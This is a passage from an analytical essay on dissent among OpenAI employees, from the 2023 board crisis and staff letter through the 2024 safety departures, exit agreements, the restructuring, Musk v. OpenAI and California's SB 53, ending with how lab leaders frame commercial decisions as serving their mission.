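On Monday, November 20, employees sent the board an open letter saying that the way it had removed Altman and Brockman had undermined the company and its mission, and that the directors were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reproduces part of the letter. The signers recalled that the executives had proposed that the directors resign, as the step that would "best serve our mission, company, stakeholders, employees and the public". They also cited the remark about destroying the company as evidence against the board. They wrote that they could not work for people who lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees".

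They demanded that every director resign, that the board appoint new independent directors, and that Altman and Brockman return. According to the text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, the signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, then said more firmly that they would do so "imminently" unless their demands were met.

OpenAI had about 770 employees. Reuters' *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023) reported about 500 signatures on the staff letter early on, equal to 65 percent of the workforce. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* put the count above 700, or 91 percent, later on Monday, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put it at 747, or 97 percent, by the end of the day. The Associated Press obtained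 a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

Murati and Sutskever were surprising signatories. Murati, whose screenshots filled Sutskever's memo, was the first to sign, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an account of Karen Hao's book on OpenAI in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志. By signing, Sutskever demanded his own resignation from the board. He said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal and would do everything he could to reunite the company.

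Employees also posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" widely on social media, which The Guardian described as a show of solidarity. The slogan is an odd choice for people defending a mission, because it doesn't mention one. It does explain their bargaining position, since the directors controlled a company whose value lay almost entirely in people who could leave.

The three outside directors held out through Monday, willing to test whether employees would quit, while investors looked for ways to sue. The directors gave in on Tuesday night. Altman returned as chief executive, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

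### Two readings of one mission

Toner's remark follows fairly directly from the Charter, which treated OpenAI as a means of benefiting humanity, though the remark sounded outrageous to people who had spent years building the company. If the directors could not believe what the chief executive told them about a potentially dangerous technology, they might conclude that humanity was better off without the company. Every employee had also agreed in writing that the Charter came first.

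The executives could also quote the Charter, which said OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge to be effective, and it couldn't be without researchers. They could add that destroying OpenAI would not have destroyed what its researchers knew. Most of them would have gone on building the same kind of model at Microsoft, which had no Charter or nonprofit board. This second argument against what the board did is the better one. Toner may have been right that the mission could in principle require OpenAI's destruction, but wrong that it required it that weekend. Sutskever took roughly this view in his deposition. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which the answer would be yes, but in November 2023 it was "definitely 'No' for me".

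The employees condemned the board for being willing to let OpenAI be destroyed, then threatened to destroy it themselves by leaving for Microsoft. That makes sense as an appeal to the mission only if they expected the board to yield, or if they thought working under Altman at Microsoft would serve humanity better than OpenAI under these directors. In their letter they argued that the directors were incompetent, which is a reason to replace them, but they said little about why Microsoft would be a suitable place to pursue the mission.

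The board also gave employees little information by which to judge the dismissal. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. That settles whether the board had the authority to dismiss Altman, but employees mostly objected to its judgment. Sutskever has since called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. He also admitted that he had relied on Murati for several accusations and had not checked them with the other people involved.

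An employee who had seen the memo might have signed the letter anyway. But the board was asking several hundred people to believe, without showing them the evidence, that they shouldn't trust Altman.

### Did they sign for the cause?

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, is the clearest case of someone who signed the staff letter for the sake of the mission. She testified in 2026 that the mission had attracted her to the company. She signed because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She understood that Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. She could believe this without thinking that Altman was honest or that the board was wrong about him.

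It also fits Packer's model of loyal dissent, because the harm she feared was partly to the group. Employees could argue about whether Altman had misled the directors, but anyone could see the harm of losing most of the company's staff. But the same fear would also motivate someone who cared only about the company, so it does little to distinguish attachment to OpenAI from attachment to safe AI.

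The board publicly accused Altman of a lack of candor, not of releasing anything dangerous, so employees who believed in the mission had no safety issue to weigh against the company's survival. Murati later said under oath that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Things*. In 2023, an employee devoted to safety might have reacted very differently to that accusation than to the phrase "not consistently candid".

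### Or for Altman?

Personal loyalty best explains the first day's resignations. Brockman and Pachocki resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job and before there was a group letter that would have made them less exposed. They had the most to lose and knew the least about how things would end. The hearts staff posted on Saturday night are also evidence of affection for Altman, although posting one required no sacrifice.

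Trust in Altman is a poor explanation for the letter as a whole. A signature does not establish that the signer trusted him, because his two most senior critics inside the company both signed. Isaac (2024) reported that Murati had taken concerns about his leadership to the board in the weeks before the dismissal. She testified in 2026 that he had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Fortune (2026) reported that Sutskever, who had written the memo, told the same jury he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

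Sutskever had also misjudged his colleagues. He told the lawyers that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way" about the dismissal. Perhaps Altman was more popular than Sutskever had noticed, even though Sutskever had worked with some employees for eight years. Or perhaps many of them did not feel strongly about Altman on Friday, but by Monday cared strongly about the company's survival.

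All this testimony comes from people with their own interests. Murati and Sutskever both run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI when he testified, and believed it was probably paying his legal fees. Musk, whose lawyers did much of the questioning, runs another competitor and lost the case, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Still, it is hard to see what Sutskever gains by admitting that he signed a letter supporting someone he thought should be dismissed.

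### Or for the money?

The dismissal interrupted an offer that let employees sell some of their shares to Thrive Capital and possibly other investors. The price valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation in a share sale earlier that year. The offer was due to end at the start of December. Fortune (2023) reported on the Monday of the letter that the buyers had not yet wired the money, and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman.

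An employee with shares worth $1 million at the old price therefore had a holding worth about $3 million, and was about two weeks from being able to sell at least part of it. Employees backed Altman, whose return protected the share price, as one would expect if equity kept them loyal. The sale went ahead after he returned and closed in February 2024, at a valuation of at least $80 billion.

Anonymous employees later acknowledged the financial motive. According to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), current and former staff told Business Insider that they had not wanted to join Microsoft, partly because they found it bureaucratic and partly because they stood to lose money. One former employee called the threat a bluff, according to Wccftech's summary of the same interviews. People who wanted the sale to go through would behave this way,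 because they would gain from threatening to leave but lose from leaving.

A bluff is consistent with the other motives too. Campbell didn't want to work for Microsoft either, because of concerns about safety. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity that weekend, but his lawyer told him not to say what it was worth, so it is hard to know how much weight to give his testimony.

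Comparing the two sides is more informative. The three directors who held out against Altman's return had no equity in OpenAI, while almost everyone who could own some ended up demanding it. OpenAI had kept equity from its independent directors so that someone could put the mission first when doing so was expensive. But those three also had no job, team or daily routine at OpenAI to lose, so equity is only one of several differences between them and the staff.

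### Or out of fear?

Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign. Toner gave a similar account in a podcast interview in May 2024, saying that employees had been told the company would end unless Altman returned immediately, which she thought was false. She said that some wanted the money from the share sale, others loved their team or their work, and many were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Toner had recently lost her board seat because of the employees' demands, and explaining their support for Altman by fear makes the board look better than explaining it by the board's mistakes. But her account is more believable than a simple story of intimidation because she allowed for several motives.

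Fear of not signing should have grown with the number of signatures. When 500 people had signed, about 270 had not, and any of them could say they had been asleep or busy. By the end of the day only 23 had not signed, few enough for colleagues to remember each one. If Altman then came back, those 23 names would amount to a list of people who hadn't wanted him. Someone with private doubts might therefore refuse at noon and sign by the evening without having changed their mind.

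The earliest signers had less reason to fear Altman, who had no position at OpenAI on Monday morning and couldn't dismiss anyone, while the board still could. Peer pressure therefore explains the last couple of hundred signatures better than the first 500.

### What 747 signatures can reveal

An employee might have most wanted the board to prevail and the company to survive, been willing to settle for Altman's return, and dreaded a collapse. By Monday the first outcome looked impossible. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the letter, wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". An employee who believed this would sign even if they thought the directors had been right about Altman. Each signature also made a collapse without him more likely, which gave the next person a stronger reason to sign. The letter is therefore evidence that nearly everyone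 preferred Altman to ruin, but not of how many preferred him to a functioning company with a different chief executive, because nobody offered them one they believed in.

Near-unanimity limits how far loyalty to Altman can explain the result. If one employee in ten, or 77 people, distrusted him, at least 54 of them must have signed, since only 23 employees did not.

Because 97 percent of the staff signed, it is also hard to make the most informative comparison, between those who signed and those who didn't. If half had signed, someone could have checked whether signers owned more shares than the rest, had joined earlier, or worked on products rather than safety. As it is, believers, shareholders and frightened people are all on the same list. The 23 others are too few to learn much from, and some of them may not have signed only because they were on vacation.

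A far smaller share of Google's workforce signed the petition against Project Maven, and executives there opposed it. At OpenAI, executives supported the letter, a rich company had guaranteed everyone a job, and all four motives favored signing. Such wide agreement is to be expected when nobody has to choose between the mission and something else they value, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI's staff would do if they had to choose.

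### What it cost and what it changed

Most employees lost very little by signing, and anyone who resigned could have started at Microsoft or Salesforce within days. They would have lost the share sale and perhaps much of their equity by leaving, but they never had to leave. Only the directors who lost their seats and the few people who quit on Friday gave up much, and those who quit soon had their jobs back.

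The employees used the language of dissent, but they were defying the board, which had formal authority over the company, in support of most of the executives who ran it day to day. The case shows how much power staff have when they and management want the same thing. Employees who objected to something Altman wanted could not expect Murati to sign their letter first, or OpenAI's biggest investor to guarantee them jobs.

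The board's decision was fully reversed, but the employees did not get everything they wanted. D'Angelo kept his seat even though they had demanded that every director resign, neither Altman nor Brockman rejoined the board at first, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. The employees also had help. Investors were threatening to sue, and Nadella had made the threat to leave believable by offering everyone a job. In 2026 he denied that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement and said Microsoft was trying to stabilize OpenAI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Even so, his job offer did more to bring Altman back than any demand could have. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, concluded that the threatened exodus ended the affair.

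The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had attributed it to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He then regained his seat on the board. OpenAI published only a summary of the report, so employees again had to accept a conclusion about Altman's honesty, this time in his favor, without seeing most of the evidence. The firm was investigating the directors' decision, so it had no reason to ask why 747 people had signed a letter.

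The board kept its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but its members and immediate priorities had changed. Taylor (2023), the new chairman, wrote that the board would focus on stabilizing the company, recruiting qualified and diverse directors, and improving its governance. Campbell, who had signed the staff letter for the sake of safety, testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the directors the letter had helped to remove.

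## OpenAI staff appeal to the charter in public and in court, 2024–2026

The agreement among OpenAI's staff did not last. Within six months of Altman's return, several people who worked on long-term safety had resigned, and some said publicly that the company was breaking its promises. This time the executives opposed the dissenters, and no investor was offering jobs to everyone who left. The dissenters had to rely on what they knew about the company and on the wording of its Charter.

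### The departures of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on AI governance, quit in April 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that he believed the company was "fairly close" to building AGI but not ready for the consequences. He had considered leaving before the board dismissed Altman, and he said the loss of three safety-minded directors afterwards "sort of sealed the deal". He also felt that Altman and Brockman had been consolidating power, though he admitted he couldn't see what went on behind the scenes.

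Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned within hours of each other in mid-May. They had led the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI far more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Sutskever, who made no complaint, said he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally and was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. The previous autumn he had accused Altman of lying, and he still had a financial stake in the company, so his farewell message is weak evidence of what he thought.

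Leike could point to an unusually precise promise. When OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, it said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem, over four years. Anyone with access to the figures could check whether the team was getting its share, whereas it is very hard to prove that a product doesn't benefit humanity. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, listed the failure to deliver that computing power among the company's troubles. But an executive could have replied that three of the four years were still to come. OpenAI dissolved the team after Leike left, and he joined Anthropic within two weeks. Leaving was much easier for him because a rival had a similar mission.

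Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced her resignation a week after Leike's. She warned that technology companies can divide the people who try to hold them accountable, and so weaken them.

By August, Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI were still there. Those who had left included the co-founder John Schulman and the researchers Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and Todor Markov. Kokotajlo told Goldman, "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," which in Packer's terms is disengagement rather than dissent.

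The count comes from one critic of the company, and it depends on whom he regarded as working on AGI safety. OpenAI still employed many people on the safety of its existing models, and some former Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could do similar work. People also left for different reasons. Schulman, who went to Anthropic, said he left to concentrate on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), not because of a lack of support at OpenAI. So the figure is fairly good evidence that OpenAI lost a lot of its safety researchers in a few months, but it doesn't show that all of them thought the company had betrayed its mission.

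Staff who stayed at OpenAI had fewer allies. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate about risks crucial.

Rosie Campbell, whose concern for safety had led her to sign the letter for Altman's return, left after OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve her AGI Readiness team. She could have looked for another job inside the company but saw none that would let her continue the work. According to The Mendocino Voice, she later testified that it would be difficult to achieve the mission without that work. When OpenAI's lawyers asked her about the huge computing power AI development requires, she said that commercial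 products needed it but it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". OpenAI's leaders shared the mission statement but disagreed with her about most of what followed from it, and they could cite the Charter's requirement that OpenAI be at the cutting edge.

### Exit agreements

The week Leike resigned, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to agree never to criticize it and to keep that agreement secret. Those who refused could lose even their vested equity.

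Kokotajlo had refused to sign, putting at risk shares that he estimated made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. His refusal is far better evidence of conviction than the signatures on the 2023 letter for Altman, because most employees gave up nothing by signing it.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Documents with his signature then surfaced, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. Within days, OpenAI said it would not cancel vested equity, and it released former employees from their promises not to criticize the company, except where the promise was mutual.

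Former staff and the journalists who published their accounts and the documents deserve most of the credit for this change. No regulator had ordered it, and no investor had asked for it in public. OpenAI gave up fairly little, since by Altman's account it had never carried out the threat. The company also needed to hire researchers who would now have heard about the agreements and might one day want to leave.

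The agreements also make the earlier silence of former employees harder to interpret. People who left OpenAI before May 2024 and said nothing may have been content or may have been protecting their savings. An employee deciding whether to trust the company in, say, 2022 would have heard less criticism from former colleagues than those colleagues would have offered if free to speak.

### The right to warn

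In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and governments did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried the signatories.

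They asked the labs to stop using agreements that prevent criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked the labs to support a culture of open criticism, and to promise not to retaliate against anyone who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. That last demand was the hardest for a company to accept, since an employee could misjudge in good faith both the danger and whether the other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

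Four of the 2024 letter's signers still worked at OpenAI, and all four withheld their names. Seven months earlier, 747 people had signed the letter supporting Altman. The comparison isn't perfect, because the organizers of the 2024 letter may have approached far fewer people and were addressing every lab. But it gives some indication of how many employees will sign a letter their executives don't support.

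### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its for-profit business would become a public benefit corporation, in which the nonprofit would keep shares but give up control. Investors had made the change urgent. Gioino explained that the $6.6 billion they had recently invested would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured. OpenAI also had to finish by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese company SoftBank. Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote of the plan, "Not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI".

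A charity, unlike an ordinary company, has a legal duty to pursue its stated purpose. Under its founding documents, OpenAI's nonprofit is "not organized for the private gain of any person". American law leaves the enforcement of such duties mainly to state attorneys general, because a charity's beneficiaries are usually the public, and courts would face a great many lawsuits if any member of the public could sue over any charity's decisions.

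California lets a few parties besides the attorney general challenge self-dealing by a charity's directors. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers listed them in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025): the charity itself, its members, its directors and officers, and anyone to whom the attorney general grants "relator status", which is permission to sue on the public's behalf. Ordinary researchers are not on the list. Shivon Zilis, a former employee who had also been a member of the nonprofit, joined Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and tried to bring such a claim. The judge ruled that she and Musk could not because neither was still a member. They had asked for relator status, but the attorney general had not replied.

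Musk did better with his claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. He had donated more than $44 million, and the judge provisionally accepted that he could sue as a settlor, someone whose gift created the trust.

This puts employees at a disadvantage, largely regardless of how much they gave up. Suppose one person donates $1 million to a nonprofit, and another takes $1 million less in pay over several years because of its mission. Both gave up the same amount for the same promise, but only the donor handed over property that a court might regard as held in trust. The employee would need a separate legal basis for a claim, such as the reference to a safety rule that Altman once suggested putting in employment contracts.

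### The former employees' brief

On April 11, 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file an amicus, or "friend of the court", brief supporting Musk's case. Such a brief lets outsiders give a judge information or arguments about someone else's lawsuit. They can't use it to add claims, demand a remedy or appeal, and the judge doesn't have to accept it.

The twelve, who included Kokotajlo, Krueger, Campbell and Markov, worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, most of them on safety or policy. They said that removing the nonprofit's control would "fundamentally violate" its mission. According to Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025), they said executives had repeatedly told staff how important the structure was, and that it had helped OpenAI recruit. The Decoder reported that some people had turned down offers from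 Google and Anthropic because they believed the nonprofit would keep development ethical. NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case* quotes their lawyer, the Harvard professor Lawrence Lessig, as writing that the conversion would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders". This is very close to what psychologists call breach of an ideological contract.

They also argued that if shareholders controlled the company, nobody could still believe the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and assist it. Shareholders would want the company to race ahead in exactly the situation where the promise applied.

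Markov went further in a sworn declaration. He called the Charter a "smoke screen" that helped OpenAI recruit and keep idealists but did nothing to restrain the company's growth. He concluded that Altman had lied to staff about the exit agreements and was therefore probably lying about other things, including the Charter. That is reasonable grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI's leaders were insincere when they wrote the Charter in 2018.

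Markov worked at Anthropic, which stood to gain from OpenAI's difficulties. But he told Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. He spoke out anyway, so equity alone did not decide what he said. He also insisted that he was supporting nonprofit control, not Musk.

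The judge refused the brief on May 1. A forum post, *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*, quotes her explanation that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help with the legal issues before her. She had accepted earlier briefs from Delaware's attorney general and from Encode, an advocacy group. The former employees' main advantage was knowing what OpenAI had told its recruits, but the judge did not need factual evidence at that stage of the case. Campbell later testified to some of those facts before a jury as Musk's witness.

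### The letter to the attorneys general

On April 23, five of the twelve joined four other former OpenAI employees and more than 20 other people in an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose approval OpenAI needed for its plan. The other signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). The signers asked the officials to stop the restructuring, demand more transparency and keep the nonprofit in control. They also warned that the officials would lose their power to oversee OpenAI if the plan went ahead.

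Nisan Stiennon, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2020, said that the company might one day build technology "that could get us all killed". In the Associated Press article *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*, he credited OpenAI for being controlled by a nonprofit with a duty to humanity, and argued that this duty barred the nonprofit from giving up control. OpenAI responded that it was adopting the same corporate form as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The letter's organizers pointed out that none of the former OpenAI staff who signed it worked at Anthropic.

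On May 5, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, attributed the decision to discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, and did not mention former employees.

### What kept the nonprofit in control

The former employees probably had less influence than the timing suggests. OpenAI changed its plan 12 days after their letter and 24 days after they filed their brief, but the attorneys general were already involved. OpenAI (2026) told the court that they spent over a year reviewing the restructuring before approving it in October 2025, so they started at least six months before the letter. Only they could withhold approval, and OpenAI couldn't collect all of SoftBank's money without that approval. A coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups had also written to California's attorney general earlier in April,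 mainly to make sure the nonprofit got a fair price for what it was giving up.

Musk contributed too, partly for competitive reasons. He owned a rival AI company, xAI, and in February 2025 led a group that offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI. In March the judge refused to block the conversion and called the question of whether Musk's donations had created a trust "a toss-up". But she also offered an early trial, and wrote that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit would cause serious and irreparable harm. Some commentators took this as encouragement to the attorneys general. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* argued instead that the judge was only describing what would follow if a trust existed. Either way, OpenAI faced a trial over its plan just when it needed to reassure investors.

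Former staff may have strengthened the officials' position by confirming that OpenAI had used nonprofit control to recruit, which outsiders could only have guessed. Their objections alone probably would not have persuaded OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge, since it had ignored similar objections from Leike and others for months. The investors who had pushed for the restructuring eventually accepted nonprofit control, but they received shares without profit caps.

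The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025. In her statement of the conditions, Delaware's attorney general confirmed the nonprofit's power over the company's directors. She added that on safety and security matters, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit can order the company to halt a release, and OpenAI must notify officials before significantly changing its governance.

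The former employees got the result they wanted on control, but no way to enforce it. If the committee approves a release that a researcher considers reckless, the researcher can complain to the attorneys general and hope that they act. The twelve had also cited OpenAI's promise to assist a rival as a reason for nonprofit control. The nonprofit kept control, but six months later OpenAI left that promise out of its new principles.

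### Musk v. OpenAI

In January 2026 the judge sent the charitable trust claim to a jury, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported. Musk had begun with 26 claims. He dropped his fraud claims two days before the trial was due to start on April 27, leaving breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

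It was never entirely clear whose interests Musk was defending. According to OpenAI, until that month he had wanted the nonprofit to pay him more than $100 billion. Three weeks before the trial, he asked the court to return the money to the nonprofit instead, remove Altman as a director and undo the restructuring. OpenAI objected that this amounted to suing on the nonprofit's behalf, which the judge had already ruled he could not do. A donor in Musk's position could seek money for himself, which was hard to reconcile with a complaint about private gain, or seek it for the charity and risk having no standing to sue.

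His expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, told the jury that the nonprofit had given up significant value in 2023 and 2025 without properly assessing what it received in return. OpenAI's lawyer answered that the nonprofit's stake in the company was now worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked whether there was any part of the mission it couldn't afford to pursue. Schizer replied that it could have had more. Campbell's complaint was that OpenAI had dissolved the teams she thought the mission required, which a larger endowment wouldn't necessarily fix.

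The jury did not rule on any of this because it found on May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) noted that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, and Musk said he would appeal. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) gave the time limit as three years. Musk filed the case in August 2024, so he was too late if he knew enough to sue before August 2021.

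A time limit on legal claims is especially a problem for people who believe in a mission. Thompson and Bunderson expected them to respond to a broken promise by staying and trying to put things right, and any legal claim they have may expire while they do.

The lawsuit nevertheless made public Sutskever's testimony about his memo, Murati's testimony about Altman's honesty, and the founders' emails on recruitment. Employees who had signed the 2023 letter could finally see much of the evidence they had lacked at the time, which OpenAI had not given them. They could see it mostly because a competitor had enough money to pay for years of litigation.

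### California's whistleblower law

Former OpenAI staff had also tried to influence legislation. In August 2024, Kokotajlo and his former colleague William Saunders wrote to California state senator Scott Wiener that OpenAI's objections to his AI safety bill, SB 1047, "do not seem in good faith". After the governor vetoed the bill, Wiener wrote a narrower one, SB 53. It took effect in January 2026 and gives some employees of frontier AI developers part of what the signers of the "Right to Warn" letter had requested.

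SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a concern to the attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone in the company with the power to investigate it. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employers can't use contracts to prevent these reports, and they can't punish people for making them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it.

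SB 53 gives employees legal standing to sue over retaliation, but not over the danger they reported or the company's failure to pursue its mission. It omits the most contentious of the "Right to Warn" demands, which was protection for someone who takes confidential information to a newspaper. An engineer with no safety duties doesn't qualify for the law's protections, though general whistleblower laws may still apply.

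SB 53 gives some of a lab's promises more force than others. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A safety researcher who discovers that a lab has skipped a test it promised in its framework can therefore report a breach of the law. If the lab instead abandons a promise that appears only in its mission statement or charter, the researcher has nothing to report under SB 53 unless the change also creates a catastrophic danger. Companies write their own frameworks and can revise them if they publish and explain the changes, so staff who want an enforceable promise have good reason to argue about the wording before publication.

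## How leaders present commercial and racing decisions as service to the mission

Leaders usually write both the promises that staff later quote and the explanations when those promises change. The explanation is often a mission reframing, which presents a decision that seems to depart from the mission as one the mission requires. Reframing can be honest, because a purpose as broad as benefiting humanity can be pursued in many ways. But a convincing reframing can also prevent dissent, because it removes the conflict that, in Packer's model, moves loyal members to object.

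Between 2019 and early 2026, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly relied on four arguments: that the mission needs capital, that safety work has to be done at the frontier, that a worse actor will win if their lab stops, and that a weaker commitment serves the mission better.

### The mission needs capital

In October 2019 Altman said OpenAI would need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably". For comparison, the charity United Way said it raised $4.6 billion a year, according to Fortune's *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised* (2019). OpenAI (2024) later said that in 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion. By 2024 it needed more than it had imagined, and it said investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In a May 2025 letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published, Altman wrote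 that serving everyone required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions.

Nobody seriously disputes that computing became very expensive, or that donations could not have paid for it. But OpenAI also changed its account of what the money was for. In 2019 it described capital as a means of building safe AGI. In its 2024 post, OpenAI said it had built its first product because it had to show revenue to raise more capital, and that it had begun delivering the mission's benefits at the same time. By May 2025 Altman was calling ChatGPT one of the most "direct fulfillments of our mission". If selling the product is the mission, an employee can hardly complain, as Jan Leike roughly did when he resigned, that products are crowding the mission out.

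OpenAI also wrote in 2024 that it had come to see the mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system". Under this view of the mission, there is no point at which OpenAI has raised enough money.

### Safety work needs a place at the frontier

Anthropic gave a more specific reason for building expensive models in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company said it existed largely because safety researchers needed to work on "frontier" systems, meaning the most capable ones. It argued that the most serious problems might appear only in models close to human ability, that some safety techniques work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how their methods hold up as models grow. The company added that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it.

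These are good reasons to give safety researchers access to frontier models, but weaker reasons to build and sell them. Anthropic replied that research isn't enough, because somebody also has to know how to put the latest safety methods into real systems quickly.

The company admitted that safety-motivated research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and that its work might bias its views. It said that if the evidence suggested that safety was close to unsolvable, it would sound the alarm and might work to halt AI progress. It also planned to promise publicly that it would develop models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards.

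In notes on *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, Matuschak was unpersuaded that the company would resist accelerating AI development, because it said nothing about incentives. Matuschak argued that founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to accelerate, so the claim needed much more support. This objection is harder to answer now that employees own billions of dollars' worth of stock.

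Anthropic also argued that a careful lab at the frontier could start a "race to the top", in which its competitors have reasons to strengthen their safeguards instead of weakening them. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to its own within a few months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with such frameworks and say the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

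Dubach (2026) points out in *Two Anthropics* that labs under the same regulatory pressure might have written similar policies anyway. The timing suggests that Anthropic had some influence, but that influence also has to outweigh the harm of adding a strong competitor to the race. Dubach proposes comparing how fast safety practices and capabilities spread, and judged in May 2026 that capabilities were spreading faster. An engineer at Anthropic can't make this comparison from their own work, so they depend on their leaders' account of the industry.

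### A worse actor will win if we stop

In 2015, OpenAI's founders were worried about Google as a rival. In his 2025 letter, Altman wanted to ensure that "democratic AI wins over authoritarian AI", and Google made a similar argument that year when it dropped its pledge not to build weapons. Leaders can name a different rival without weakening the argument, because they can nearly always point to someone less careful.

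Amodei made a more uncomfortable version of this argument in July 2025, when he told staff on Slack that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The company had earlier turned down Saudi money, according to The American Bazaar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasted the message with his earlier view that democracies should "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world". He accepted in the message that the investment would enrich dictators and wrote that he wasn't thrilled about it, but that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

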